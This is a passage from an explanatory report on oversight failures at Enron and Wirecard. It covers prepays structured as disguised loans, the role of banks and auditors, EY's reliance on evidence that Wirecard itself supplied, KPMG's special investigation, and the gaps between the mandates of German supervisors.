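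Launer knew about Off Wall Street's objections and thought they were easy to answer. Chanos testified that when he met analysts from CSFB and Salomon Smith Barney in early 2001, they saw some of the same troubling signs, and one called Enron a "trust me" story. Launer and his counterpart Raymond Niles confirmed the meetings but said they had based their views on the strength of Enron's main business.

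The analysts' employers also earned fees from Enron, which may explain the analysts' optimism better than their reliance on audited accounts does. The four analysts who testified denied that the fees had influenced them. A "buy" recommendation carried little information in any case, because fewer than 2 percent of such analysts' recommendations in 2001 were to sell.

### The annual reports that the SEC did not review

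The SEC's staff finished reviewing Enron's 1997 annual report in February 1999. They aimed to review each company every three years, so Enron's next review was due in 2002. They did not review its annual reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000. In August 2001, press articles about Enron's accounting led the staff to mark its next annual report for review, but Enron went bankrupt before filing it.

An earlier SEC decision about Enron also relied on auditors. In 1991 a gas-trading subsidiary asked the SEC to let it use mark-to-market accounting, under which it would record all the expected future profit from a long-term contract on the day it signed. Enron supported the request with letters from two audit firms, Andersen and Ernst & Young. It also assured the SEC that independent auditors could objectively verify how it separated the part of each contract it would value this way.

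The SEC's staff questioned Enron for months before agreeing in January 1992 to let it use mark-to-market accounting. Enron then wrote that it would start a year earlier than the staff had approved, and the SEC apparently did not reply. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, the SEC had no procedure for checking whether Enron kept to the terms. Many of the contracts had no market price, so Enron valued them with its own models, and the committee found evidence that Enron had, at the least, overestimated their value.

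In another case, two regulators left a task to each other. In April 2000 Enron applied to the SEC for an exemption from a law on utility holding companies. Filing the application in good faith was enough to bring Enron benefits from a second agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Report Reveals “Systemic and Catastrophic Failure” of Financial Oversight in Enron Case* (2002), each agency said that the other should have judged whether the application was in good faith. Enron kept the benefits, and the SEC had still not ruled on the application two and a half years later.

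A reviewer who read note 16 to the 2000 accounts would have had good questions to ask. Enron disclosed there that it had put about $1.2 billion of assets into new entities, including its own shares and rights to as many as 18 million more. It had then used contracts with these entities as hedges and recorded about $500 million of revenue from them. Enron did not explain how entities that depended so heavily on its stock would pay for its losses. It also disclosed that it had sold the optical cable for $30 million in cash and a $70 million promise to pay, at a profit of $67 million. Enron had therefore sold an asset it carried at about $33 million to its finance chief's partnership for three times as much.

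The note also contained Enron's unsupported claim that the terms were reasonable, and a reviewer could have asked for the evidence.

Enron filed its 2000 report in April 2001, and the Senate staff thought that an SEC review at the usual pace would probably have only hastened the collapse. The SEC had a better chance with the 1999 report, which Enron filed on 30 March 2000, about a month before the Finance Committee considered the first Raptor. That report's version of the note covered fewer deals but named LJM and LJM2.

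But even an early review might have failed. The 1997 accounts were already wrong, and the SEC's 15 comments on them barely touched on the practices that later came to light. If reviewers had asked about LJM2 in 2000, Enron could have answered that its board had approved it and Andersen had reviewed it.

### How a prepaid trade worked as a loan

Some of Enron's banks knew more than anyone who depended on the accounts, because they had helped create the transactions, mostly prepays, that made the accounts misleading. In an ordinary prepay, a customer pays now for oil or gas that the seller will deliver later. The seller owes goods, so a change in the market price benefits one side and hurts the other. Enron and its banks kept the form of such a sale but arranged the contracts so that neither side gained or lost when the price moved.

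JPMorgan Chase (Chase) did this through an offshore company called Mahonia. The SEC (2003) described how the price risk passed from Enron to Mahonia, then to Chase, and back to Enron. A simplified example can use the terms of a prepay that CSFB made with Enron in December 2000. Enron raised $150 million for nine months at 0.75 percentage points above LIBOR, the rate at which banks lent to one another. If LIBOR was 6.25 percent a year, Enron owed 7 percent a year, or about $7.9 million in interest for the nine months.

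On the first day, Chase pays Mahonia $150 million for oil that Mahonia will deliver in nine months, and Mahonia pays Enron $150 million for the same oil. In a separate contract, Enron agrees to pay Chase a fixed $157.9 million in nine months, and Chase agrees to pay Enron whatever that quantity of oil is then worth. The table shows the outcome if the price of oil has fallen or risen by then.

| Enron's position after nine months ($ million) | Oil worth 120 | Oil worth 200 |
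|---|---|---|
| Oil that Enron delivers to Chase through Mahonia | −120.0 | −200.0 |
| Market value that Chase pays Enron | +120.0 | +200.0 |
| Fixed sum that Enron pays Chase | −157.9 | −157.9 |
| Total | −157.9 | −157.9 |

Enron receives $150 million and pays back $157.9 million whatever happens to the oil price. Chase's only risk is that Enron will not pay, the same risk a lender takes. The SEC alleged in its complaint that Chase itself considered the prepays unsecured loans and decided whether to make them mainly by judging Enron's credit.

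*The Role of the Financial Institutions in Enron's Collapse* (Roach, 2002), testimony by the Senate subcommittee's chief investigator, listed four conditions for treating such a deal as trading. The parties had to be independent, the trades could not be linked, the price risk had to be real, and there had to be a business reason for the trades. Roach concluded that the prepays he examined met none of them.

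Enron raised more than $8 billion in this way over about six years, mostly from Chase and Citigroup. It recorded the money as operating cash flow and listed what it owed among roughly $20 billion of trading liabilities. Roach calculated that honest accounting would have raised Enron's debt at the end of 2000 from about $10 billion to $14 billion and cut its operating cash flow from about $3.2 billion to $1.7 billion. The rating agencies depended on Enron's debt and cash flow figures. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Moody's and S&P did not know the extent or nature of the prepays, and knowing would have significantly affected their ratings.

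### Lenders who were deceived and banks that knew

Neither a bank that simply lent to Enron nor an investor who bought its bonds could have found the prepays in the accounts. Both based their judgements on those accounts, which were wrong.

Some of the insurers that guaranteed prepays may also belong in this group. The magazine CFO reported that an underwriter named Crinnion, writing for the insurer Kemper, called the guarantees "onerous" but recommended them because of Enron's strong balance sheet, cash flow and available credit. Prepays had improved the balance sheet and cash flow, and banks had supplied the credit. After the bankruptcy the insurers refused to pay, arguing that Chase had disguised loans as trades. Chase replied that the insurers had known the deals were a form of financing. It eventually settled with all 11 insurers for about 60 percent of the $965 million at stake, according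 to Insurance Journal's *J.P. Morgan Settles Surety Cases with All 11 Companies* (2003).

The people who arranged the prepays cannot claim that the accounts misled them about those deals. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Knowledge and Participation of Financial Institutions in Enron Prepays* (2002) includes a 1998 email in which a Chase banker wrote that Enron loved the deals because it was "able to hide funded debt from their equity analysts". In 1999 Citigroup accepted an unwritten promise that Enron would repay $190 million early, because a written promise would have meant recording the trade as debt in the accounts.

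A lawyer at CSFB worried that a prepay was "an accounting driven transaction", and the bank reviewed the risk to its reputation. It asked Enron to confirm six points, including that senior managers knew about the deal and that Enron was responsible for deciding how to account for it. Enron agreed orally but refused to put anything in writing, and CSFB went ahead. The review had found the right problem, but the bank then asked who would be responsible for the accounting when it already had reason to doubt that the accounting was right.

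Chase also helped supply the evidence for the accounting. In September 2001 Andersen wanted a letter from Mahonia to support the claim that Mahonia was independent. On a recorded call, Chase and Enron employees discussed sending one without Chase's name on the letterhead and from a separate fax number. The letter would only look like external confirmation, because Mahonia was part of the arrangement Andersen was checking. Chase left the accounting to Enron and Andersen, while Andersen relied partly on a letter Chase had helped arrange.

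Andersen knew the purpose of the prepays, since one of its emails in 1998 described Enron's search for ways to bring in cash "without accounting for it as debt". It did recommend to Causey that Enron disclose the prepays more fully, but he declined.

Even the banks that knew the purpose of Enron's prepays did not know the total, because each could see only its own trades and had to guess at the other banks'. In October 2001 a Chase employee learned that Enron had $5 billion of prepays outstanding and sent an astonished email, to which a colleague replied, "shutup and delete this email".

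Citigroup came closest to a proper check. After colleagues questioned how reliable and complete Enron's audited accounts were, bankers at Citigroup's securities arm, Salomon Smith Barney, made their own estimate of Enron's debt. Their November 1999 figure was 38 percent higher than Enron's, although Citigroup later said that this first analysis may have counted some items twice. By April 2001 the gap was between 57 and 92 percent.

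An informed lender should look behind the accounts in this way. But Citigroup also moved some of its own risk to investors by selling them bonds through trusts called Yosemite. It did not tell them that the money would mainly go towards repaying Enron's debt to Citigroup, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. Niles, Salomon Smith Barney's stock analyst, recommended Enron's shares until 26 October 2001. Banks are supposed to keep their bankers' confidential information from their analysts. The public therefore received a recommendation based on the published accounts, while bankers at the same firm had a better estimate.

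Chase's chief executive, Bill Harrison, denied that the bank had knowingly helped Enron misrepresent its finances (CNN/Money, *J.P. Morgan defends Enron role*, 2002), but the emails make that hard to accept. On 28 July 2003, Chase agreed to pay $135 million to settle the SEC's case, and Citigroup agreed to pay $120 million, of which $101 million concerned Enron. The Deseret News reported that the two banks would also pay $50 million to New York state and city, and that the Manhattan district attorney would not pursue charges.

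Neither bank admitted or denied the SEC's claims, so the settlements do not show what a court would have decided. Stephen Cutler, the SEC's head of enforcement, said the same day that anyone who knows, or has reason to know, that they are helping a company mislead its investors is breaking securities law. By that standard, a bank that understood what a prepay was for could not protect itself by leaving the accounting to Enron.

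## Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion: evidence supplied by the company being checked

An auditor with no stake in the answer may still depend on evidence that the company could have written, altered or selected. At Enron, Andersen fell short of independence because it had helped design the deals it reviewed. At Wirecard, the greater weakness was the evidence. Mollers's *The Wirecard Accounting Scandal in Germany* reports that the auditor, EY, gave Wirecard's accounts an unqualified opinion every year from 2009 to 2018. Much of what EY knew about the money that later proved to be missing came from Wirecard's executives, business partners close to them, or a trustee acting for the company.

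The most detailed account of these audits is Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), usually called the Wambach report after the accountant who led the work. A German parliamentary committee of inquiry appointed the team, which spent a month reading EY's working papers. The team relied only on what EY had documented and did not judge any audit as a whole.

### Why the profits never had to reach Wirecard

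When a shopper pays a website by card, one firm transmits the payment data. Another firm, called the acquirer, collects the money and passes it to the merchant, minus a fee. If the goods never arrive and the merchant cannot refund the shopper, the acquirer has to. Wirecard did both jobs for many merchants, using its own bank. Wirecard said that outside partners did both jobs for other merchants. The main partners were Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines.

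EY recorded two reasons for this arrangement. Some merchants were in places where Wirecard's bank had no licence. Others sold pornography, gambling or similar services, and Wirecard risked losing its Visa licence if it handled too many of them. Wirecard said the partners owed it commissions because it found these merchants, looked after them and bore the losses if they failed. It had no contracts with the merchants, supposedly to protect its reputation. These explanations were plausible, but the arrangement left the merchants' contracts and payment data with the partners, where an auditor of Wirecard could not easily see them.

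In 2014 the business supplied half of Wirecard's revenue and about three quarters of its operating profit before depreciation. Yet Wirecard received very little of the money, and it also had to explain why.

The reason was that Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses, so it had to leave money with them as security in case merchants failed. For services that shoppers pay for in advance, such as subscriptions, the contracts set this security at 33 percent of the past twelve months' payments. If a partner handled €300 million of such payments in a year, Wirecard would have to leave €99 million. If the payments grew to €450 million the next year, the security would have to rise by €49.5 million. A commission of €45 million would go entirely toward that increase, and Wirecard would report the profit without receiving any cash.

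At first, the partners supposedly kept this money themselves. Later, a trustee supposedly held it in escrow accounts, where money is set aside until agreed conditions are met. Wirecard counted the balances as its own cash. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), Wirecard recorded about €1 billion of payments from the partners into these accounts from 2016 to 2018, but only €85 million into its accounts at its own bank.

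Rödl & Partner thought Wirecard's partners had little need for so much security, because they could already claim against the merchants, hold back part of the merchants' takings, wait six to nine months before paying Wirecard its commissions, and draw on separate cash deposits. EY's papers recorded no losses on the partner business from 2011 to 2018. Wirecard's risk report for early 2014 put the possible loss at €41,500.

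The bookkeeping for the escrow accounts was circular. Each quarter the trustee sent Wirecard a letter stating the balance, and Wirecard made a single adjustment to its books to match. The trustee then confirmed the balance to EY. KPMG found no differences between the books and the letters, which was to be expected because Wirecard had copied the balances from the letters.

### How an auditor confirms a bank balance

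To confirm an ordinary bank balance, an auditor asks the company for a list of its accounts and written permission for the bank to answer. After that, the company should have no part in the exchange. The auditor looks up the bank's address and sends the request herself, and asks the bank to reply directly to her. ISA 505, the international standard on external confirmation, requires the auditor to keep control of the requests. EY audited Wirecard under German standards, which require auditors to consider how reliable each piece of evidence is.

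A reply can still be false, because the address may belong to a forger or an employee at the bank may be helping the company. The auditor therefore compares the account number, balance and signature with other records. She can also call the bank's central office for such enquiries, using a number the company did not give her. If she still has doubts, she can trace payments into the account on the bank's statements, or ask the company to move some of the money to another bank where she can see it arrive.

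A trustee makes it harder to confirm a balance with the bank. The account is in the trustee's name, so the bank may not know that the money belongs to anyone else, and it needs the trustee's permission to answer the auditor. A letter from the trustee is evidence only of what the trustee claims to hold. The auditor needs the bank to confirm that the money is there, and the trust agreement to establish whose it is. If the trustee won't let the bank answer, the auditor should treat the refusal as a red flag.

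### The search for PayEasy

EY was suspicious enough in its audit for 2014 to bring in its own forensic investigators, which Rödl & Partner considered unusual for a regular audit. One of the investigators' tasks was to establish that PayEasy existed. PayEasy owed Wirecard €62.5 million, about 18 percent of what customers owed the group.

In March 2015 an EY investigator in the Philippines went to the address Wirecard had supplied for PayEasy. The building's managers said PayEasy had moved out, but they did not know when or where to. PayEasy's website did not work, and a telephone number from the official register was always busy. The Philippine companies regulator listed PayEasy but could not say whether it was still active, and the latest document on file was from 2011.

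The answers to these questions came through Wirecard. On 13 March someone signing as PayEasy's financial controller emailed Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, to explain that the register was out of date. Marsalek forwarded the email to the finance chief, Burkhard Ley, who forwarded it to EY. This took 31 minutes. A later email attributed the wrong address on PayEasy's invoices to an old template, but the invoices kept that address until September. Rödl & Partner found no sign that EY had checked any of the emails. EY's memorandum on the search ended with no objections.

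An email that has passed through two of the company's executives is no better as evidence than a document the company wrote itself, whoever's name is on it. EY did obtain written confirmations from three partners that they owed Wirecard a total of €128.4 million, and the figures matched Wirecard's books exactly. But these partners were not neutral. PayEasy's stated revenue for 2014 was about €72 million, and Wirecard had booked almost €76 million of revenue through it. Depending on how PayEasy kept its accounts, Wirecard may have been its only source of business. A confirmation from outside a company can therefore still come from someone with a strong reason to please it.

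EY also looked for actual payments. It found €23 million that had arrived on 30 December 2014 to settle PayEasy's debts, but the money came from a different company in Singapore. An auditor noted that the payer was an unknown third party, but the papers record no further work on the payment. Outside sources confirmed only a tenth of the €11.3 million owed by a separate group of customers, and EY accepted internal notes from Marsalek for the rest.

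### Ten auditors and one description

For the 2015 accounts, EY wrote a long memorandum on how Wirecard should record the partner business. One senior manager prepared it, and nine colleagues approved all or part of it in March 2016. On the main question, EY agreed that Wirecard could count the whole fee that merchants paid as its own revenue, including the partners' share, because Wirecard controlled the merchant relationships and carried most of the risk.

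The evidence for that control consisted largely of Wirecard's own statements. Ley and Stephan von Erffa, the head of accounting, signed a statement that EY had understood the business correctly. EY had also travelled to Dubai in March 2015 and met Wirecard and Al Alam, whose managers confirmed how the security worked. Mollers wrote, however, that EY's staff never visited Wirecard's Asian subsidiaries. Rödl & Partner found no contracts between the partners and either the merchants or the partners' banks, and no emails showing Wirecard dealing with the merchants.

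The memorandum also described how Wirecard checked that the partners had not spent its money, which their contracts did not require them to keep in separate accounts. Wirecard's executives asked the partners' managers about it in meetings, which nobody formally documented, and listened for bad news in the industry. The nine colleagues who approved the memorandum could judge whether its conclusions followed from this description, but they had no independent evidence that the description was true.

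### A warning from EY in India

In early summer 2016 EY's German auditors received a serious warning from within their own network. It concerned an Indian group, Hermes, that Wirecard had bought from an investment fund. An audit partner at EY India reported a conversation with Hermes's finance chief and named a second EY partner as a witness. He made the following allegations:

- Senior managers of Wirecard might secretly own part of the fund.
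- Hermes had to invent sales to reach the targets for a further payment of €110 million to the fund, and von Erffa had given the instructions.
- Hermes's finance chief had asked what "personal compensation" the auditor would expect for approving the sales.

EY raised the allegations with Wirecard's management and supervisory boards on 8 September, and Ley offered to disclose his personal finances. Four days later he withdrew the offer. On the same day, Wirecard's management board hired EY's forensic team to investigate, in what became Project Ring. The investigators were now working for the board whose conduct was in question, and they needed its cooperation to get data and interviews. By February 2017 they still had no reliable record of the transactions.

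On 29 March 2017 EY told both boards that it would qualify its opinion on the 2016 accounts unless it soon received evidence on more than 20 open questions. A qualified opinion would have shown investors that EY had reservations about the accounts. On 3 April Markus Braun, the chief executive, told EY that the allegations seemed to come from two people's dislike of each other. The next day the forensic team reported signs that someone had deliberately raised Hermes's earnings, and said its work on the other allegations was unfinished. EY gave the group accounts an unqualified opinion on 5 April.

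According to Rödl & Partner, EY had settled the open questions mainly with statements from the executives. To check whether senior managers had a stake in the fund, EY asked them to sign a declaration, and von Erffa was among those who signed. In its planning slides for this audit, EY had told staff to give such statements less weight than outside evidence. EY did receive some outside evidence the day before the opinion, in two letters confirming debts to Wirecard's Singapore subsidiary. The person who signed one of them also worked for PayEasy.

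Project Ring ended in April 2018 without the planned interviews. The forensic team wrote that its findings could support the allegations but neither confirmed nor refuted them, and EY's auditors concluded that the accounts were unaffected.

The Indian warning was about the honesty of people who were also vouching for the partner business. That gave EY good reason to stop accepting their explanations and go to the banks, even though the warning was not about the escrow accounts and a full investigation of Hermes might not have examined them.

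### Letters from the trustee, but none from the bank

From 2016 to 2018, the trustee supposedly kept all the escrow money at one bank. Ciferi, an auditing blog, identifies the bank as OCBC in Singapore and reports that OCBC later said no such account had ever existed. The obvious test in any of those years would have been to get a reply directly from OCBC.

Alexander Geschonneck, who led KPMG's investigation, told the German parliament that he had found "no account information and no bank documents", the NZ Herald reported. He added that KPMG's checks were "not rocket science". Geschonneck works for one of EY's competitors, but his testimony agrees with the other evidence. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* describes a later addendum by Rödl & Partner on the 2018 audit. The addendum found that EY had apparently tested the partner revenue only indirectly,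 through confirmations from the partners and the trustee, and had not fully checked the payment systems of Senjo and Al Alam.

In a follow-up for the parliament, Rödl & Partner found that two confirmation letters dated 2 December 2016 gave no account numbers. Earlier letters had included them, as trustees and banks normally do. This omission and two other irregularities could have raised doubts about the letters' reliability.

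A civil court in Munich has since declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they greatly overstated the company's assets. According to BTW Media, the court did not need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forgeries.

### How far EY's defence goes

EY, which has faced many lawsuits over these audits, argues that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, BNN Bloomberg reported. It has also said that its auditors worked professionally and in good faith.

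This argument has some merit. An audit is not a criminal investigation, and German standards let auditors treat a company's documents as genuine unless something suggests otherwise. Fraud is also harder to find when senior managers take part, because they can override the company's controls. Rödl & Partner acknowledged that warning signs are easier to see in hindsight, and that EY might hold other papers that would change the assessment.

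But EY had noticed many of the signs itself. It sent investigators to look for PayEasy, noted that a payer was unknown and threatened to qualify its opinion. Its papers record no further work on the unknown payer, and in the other two cases it accepted answers that came from, or through, the executives it was checking. Auditors ask banks to confirm balances because the company might be lying about them, so the elaborateness of the lie is a weak excuse for not asking.

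### What KPMG could and could not verify

In October 2019, after the *Financial Times* questioned the partner business in several articles, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG had no earlier opinions on Wirecard's accounts to defend, and it reported only to the supervisory board. It was about as independent as any firm Wirecard could have hired, but it still relied on Wirecard and the partners for most of its evidence.

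They supplied some documents months late and others not at all. Almost all the documents KPMG did receive were electronic copies, which it could not authenticate. The original trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard in late 2019, just as the investigation was starting, and reportedly no longer answered enquiries.

KPMG reported on 27 April 2020 that it could not say whether the revenue from the three partners in 2016 to 2018 existed. It had verified the €85 million that reached Wirecard's own bank. It had also used the partners' statements to recalculate about three quarters of the revenue, but this checked only the arithmetic, not whether the figures in the statements were true. For the €1 billion in the escrow accounts, it had letters from the trustee but no bank statements or bank confirmations for those years.

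KPMG's work on the merchants had the same limit. The *Financial Times* had named 34 supposed customers of one partner, several of which had closed down. Wirecard answered that the names were labels for groups of other merchants, but it never supplied the real names for 2016 to 2018. For 2019 it provided a list of 33 companies. KPMG found 32 of them in official registers, but registration does not prove that a company ever made a payment through Wirecard's partners.

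KPMG came closest to reassurance when it examined more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. Wirecard said the records came from its own new platform, so KPMG did not need the partners to provide them. The totals differed from the partners' statements by at most 0.017 percent, and KPMG had so far found no significant reason to doubt that the data were authentic. It stressed that this was an interim result, and it still planned to contact merchants and trace the payments to the bank accounts. Those steps were essential because the records and statements would also match if Wirecard had invented both.

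The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that von Erffa had admitted forging documents KPMG had requested. Police found evidence that KPMG and EY had both received forged papers in early 2020 about a €50 million payment in 2018, supposedly from one of the escrow accounts. Von Erffa denied any part in the wider fraud.

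Wirecard described the results very differently in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), published on 3 May. It wrote that the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 had been "verified" to the standard of an annual audit. The evidence it listed included the balance confirmations from the partners and trustees, which KPMG had found insufficient.

### Two banks in the Philippines

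An Asian law firm had taken over as trustee in late 2019 and, by the time KPMG reported, had supposedly transferred the escrow money to two banks in the Philippines. Wirecard could not show KPMG that anyone had assessed the law firm's reliability before handing over the money. The management board's resolution appointing the firm was dated 20 February 2020, about three months after it took over.

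KPMG had copies of statements for four accounts in the new trustee's name. Each showed a first deposit of €1,000 and then a large transfer on 16 December 2019. None mentioned Wirecard or showed where the money had come from.

KPMG then visited the banks. On 4 March 2020 a branch employee at one of them said that the money there was held for Wirecard. Later that month EY received confirmations from both banks that named Wirecard companies as the owners, and sent scans to KPMG. An investigator could easily have stopped here, because the employee's statement and both confirmations agreed.

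KPMG did not accept this. It wanted the neutral departments that handle such requests, not a branch, to reply to it directly. Those replies did not arrive in time, supposedly because of the coronavirus pandemic, so KPMG wrote that it could not yet judge whether the letters to EY were reliable.

In June both banks replied that the accounts did not exist and that the confirmations were fraudulent, according to Forensic Legibility's *Corporate Treasury Verification Failure Through Unconfirmed Trustee Account Balances at Wirecard*. The case study is unsigned, but Wirecard's own announcements support it. On 18 June the company said that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in trust accounts and that there were signs of false confirmations. EY refused to certify the 2019 accounts. On 22 June Wirecard's board said that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June the company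 filed for insolvency.

The two banks could answer from their own records, and Wirecard did not control the departments that replied. The branch employee and the earlier letters had also seemed to meet both of these conditions. Auditors therefore have to choose the person who answers as carefully as they choose the institution.

### The trial of Markus Braun

The criminal trial began in Munich in December 2022. Braun's co-defendants are Wirecard's former head of accounting and Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the company's Dubai subsidiary and is the prosecution's main witness. Bellenhaus has confirmed the main charges, including that the partner business was made up. Marsalek disappeared in 2020.

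Braun argues that, without his knowledge, a group around Marsalek diverted the partner business's real profits. On 14 September 2026 the judges called this theory speculation, the Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported. The presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that extensive investigation had produced no sign of embezzlement or of the business itself. He also warned the defendants that if the court convicts them, it could confiscate what they had earned from the alleged crimes, almost €39 million in Braun's case.

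EY's audits can be judged even though these remarks are not a verdict. Even if Braun is right that the partners made real profits and somebody stole them, the money was missing from the escrow accounts when the trustee's letters said it was there. Whether or not he is right, a direct answer from the bank would have been better evidence than the letters.

Braun has been in custody since July 2020. In October 2026 he spoke about Marsalek for the first time since his arrest and said he regretted how he had dealt with Marsalek, according to ntv's *Ex-Wirecard-Chef Braun bereut seinen Umgang mit Marsalek* (2026). The prosecutors have not yet said what sentences they want. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported that Braun has asked for a full day in court for his closing statement before the verdict on 14 January 2027.

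## Wirecard's supervisors, boards and lenders: tasks that fell between mandates

The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), the private first stage of Germany's accounting supervision, had been examining Wirecard's accounts for eight months when KPMG began its investigation in October 2019. FREP suspended its work to wait for KPMG's report, and BaFin, the second stage, did not object.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed both bodies after Wirecard's collapse. Its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found that they disagreed about which of them should deal with suspected fraud. Each thought the job belonged to the other or to a prosecutor, which created a mandate gap.

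### What FREP and BaFin could do

FREP had about 15 examiners and a yearly budget of €6.2 million, funded by fees on listed companies. In 2020 German accounting supervision covered 548 companies, and FREP carried out 80 to 100 full examinations a year, plus some narrower ones. Its examiners had an average of 26 years of professional experience. Participation was voluntary, which FREP thought made companies more open. Companies had refused only 33 of 1,537 examinations.

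The voluntary system also left FREP with few ways to check a company's answers. It could question only the people the company had named, and it needed the company's permission to speak to the auditor. FREP told ESMA that it could not ask third parties whether a contract or other evidence was genuine.

BaFin's accounting team was smaller, with the equivalent of ten full-time staff, six of whom reviewed accounts. BaFin could demand information from a company, its employees and its auditor, and inspect the company's offices, but only after taking over an examination from FREP. If the company was cooperating with FREP, BaFin needed "substantial doubts" about FREP's work to take over. It had taken over examinations several times, always after FREP had finished.

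It was hard for BaFin to form such doubts earlier. FREP believed that confidentiality rules kept it from sharing details of unfinished examinations, so BaFin relied mostly on brief updates at quarterly meetings. In May 2020, BaFin demanded a written report on an ongoing examination for the first time since FREP's creation. FREP described the examination's topics, timeline and documents, and BaFin saw no reason to step in. ESMA questioned whether such a report gave BaFin enough information to make that judgment.

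### The examination of 2019 and 2020

FREP had examined Wirecard once before, in a routine examination of the 2014 accounts that it opened in 2015 and closed in December 2016 without finding an error. During that examination, a whistle-blower questioned the amounts Wirecard said it owed and was owed in its card-acceptance business. The whistle-blower offered to talk, but FREP believed confidentiality rules did not allow the conversation. ESMA thought FREP should at least have asked Wirecard how many partners it had and where they were.

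In February 2017, after a critical article in *Manager Magazin*, BaFin asked FREP whether the article changed its view. FREP replied that it had already considered the allegations, and BaFin accepted this. An internal BaFin memo said that failing to explain Wirecard's business intelligibly did not break any accounting rule. Neither body examined the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 before Wirecard became insolvent.

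FREP later defended its first examination by citing a prosecution witness who said Wirecard's managers had decided on the fraud in late 2015. If that is right, the 2014 accounts may have contained less to find, but the next three years of accounts, which nobody selected for examination, become more important.

The second examination began after the *Financial Times* reported suspicions of forged contracts and circular payments at Wirecard's Asian subsidiaries, on 30 January 2019 and twice in early February. On 15 February BaFin asked FREP to examine revenue in Singapore in the accounts for the first half of 2018. The suspicious transactions came to about €37 million over several years, which FREP did not consider material for a company of Wirecard's size.

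On 29 March the newspaper questioned whether the partner business was real. It reported that three partners had supplied about half of Wirecard's revenue and almost all its profit in 2016. FREP knew of the articles but did not discuss whether to widen its examination. A whistle-blower sent BaFin a link to the first article on 3 April, and BaFin passed the complaint to the teams responsible for banks, money laundering and company announcements. Its accounting team did not learn of the articles until October. For seven months, therefore, the examination covered revenue in Singapore but not the partner business.

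After another article in October, FREP and BaFin agreed to add the partner business. By then FREP had decided to wait for KPMG's investigation. It did not ask for the engagement letter, which set out what KPMG would investigate, until 17 December, and it received the letter on 21 January 2020, three months after it began relying on the investigation.

FREP had some reason to wait for KPMG's report. Press reports put KPMG's budget at about €10 million, more than FREP spent on all its work in a year, and ESMA accepted that relying on KPMG could be efficient. ESMA was more critical of FREP's response after KPMG reported on 27 April that it had no bank evidence for €1 billion. FREP analysed the public version of the report and sent Wirecard a long list of questions on 22 May. ESMA thought FREP should have focused immediately on the missing revenue and cash, and sought contact with KPMG, the auditor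 and the supervisory board.

Matthias Hauer, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, made a similar complaint in a speech a week after Wirecard filed for insolvency (Hauer, 2020, *Rede zum Fall Wirecard am 02.07.2020*). FREP had explained that it evaluated the report and wrote to the company again, and Hauer contrasted this with the speed of Wirecard's collapse. FREP had planned to send a provisional finding of error in July but brought this forward to 26 June, the day after the insolvency filing.

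### Who was supposed to look for fraud

FREP thought it could handle fraud by ordinary employees or in a subsidiary, because a company's managers would normally investigate and correct the accounts. It said it had neither the powers nor the resources to handle fraud by top managers, because the managers who answered its questions could send it false documents.

BaFin argued that parliament had created the two-stage system in response to accounting scandals, so FREP was responsible for cases of suspected fraud too. FREP answered that BaFin knew how limited FREP's powers were, so it could have taken over the examination if it suspected fraud. BaFin replied that suspected fraud was not a legal ground for taking over an examination.

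FREP and BaFin had discussed the subject at a meeting on 1 October 2015, but they read the minutes differently. FREP understood them to mean that the system was not designed to investigate suspected crimes. BaFin thought they meant only that the system was not designed to investigate such cases *fully*, and that FREP was still responsible for the first part of an investigation. Neither seems to have discovered the disagreement before ESMA asked.

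Prosecutors had the powers that FREP and BaFin lacked, and both bodies were legally required to notify them if an examination raised suspicion of a crime. FREP did so only after it had identified an accounting error, because it did not want to accuse a company falsely. It referred eight companies between 2006 and 2018. BaFin said press reports alone were not enough for it to report a suspected crime. Munich prosecutors decided on 4 February 2019 not to open a case against Wirecard over the Singapore allegations, because the possible misconduct had taken place outside Germany.

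No one with the power to search offices was investigating Wirecard, and those examining its accounts could not obtain outside evidence that might have interested a prosecutor. That left only KPMG investigating the partner business in depth, and it depended on Wirecard for access to documents.

ESMA did not expect either supervisor to look for fraud without signs of it, and noted that the relevant EU directive and guidelines do not mention fraud. It did expect them to ask questions when they saw signs of trouble. By that standard, the gap in the law explains only part of what happened, because FREP could have done more without new powers. It asked Wirecard in April 2019 for permission to speak to EY, received no formal approval, and did not ask again until May 2020. Wirecard apparently offered a meeting with its managers in January 2020, but FREP did not arrange one.

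### A technology company that owned a bank

BaFin supervised banks as well as company accounts, and Wirecard owned a bank. If BaFin had classed Wirecard's parent company as a financial holding company, it would have had a second reason to supervise the group. In December 2018 it told the European Central Bank that it did not think the parent company qualified. Germany's finance ministry later confirmed that this left only Wirecard Bank under BaFin's supervision.

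The classification affected what BaFin inspected. In July 2019, BaFin sent inspectors to Wirecard Bank for three days to check its anti-money-laundering controls. But Wirecard booked much of its partner revenue outside the bank, through subsidiaries in Dubai and Ireland and a technology company near Munich. The finance ministry thought large payment companies should generally fall under financial supervision, but said Germany could not change this alone under EU law.

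It was even less clear who was responsible for supervising the parent company's own compliance with anti-money-laundering rules. German states supervise some kinds of business for compliance with these rules, and on 25 February 2020 the district government of Lower Bavaria told BaFin that it believed it was responsible for Wirecard and asked for BaFin's final view. They were still discussing the question on 27 May, according to ESMA's timeline. On 25 June, the day Wirecard filed for insolvency, Bavaria's interior ministry said the matter was still unresolved, but the state government did not think Lower Bavaria was responsible.

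The authorities had not settled who should supervise Wirecard's parent company for money laundering, although *Der Spiegel*, the *Financial Times* and others had been reporting or repeating allegations of it since 2016. This was a clearer gap between mandates than the one between FREP and BaFin, because FREP at least had a narrow examination open.

### The short-selling ban

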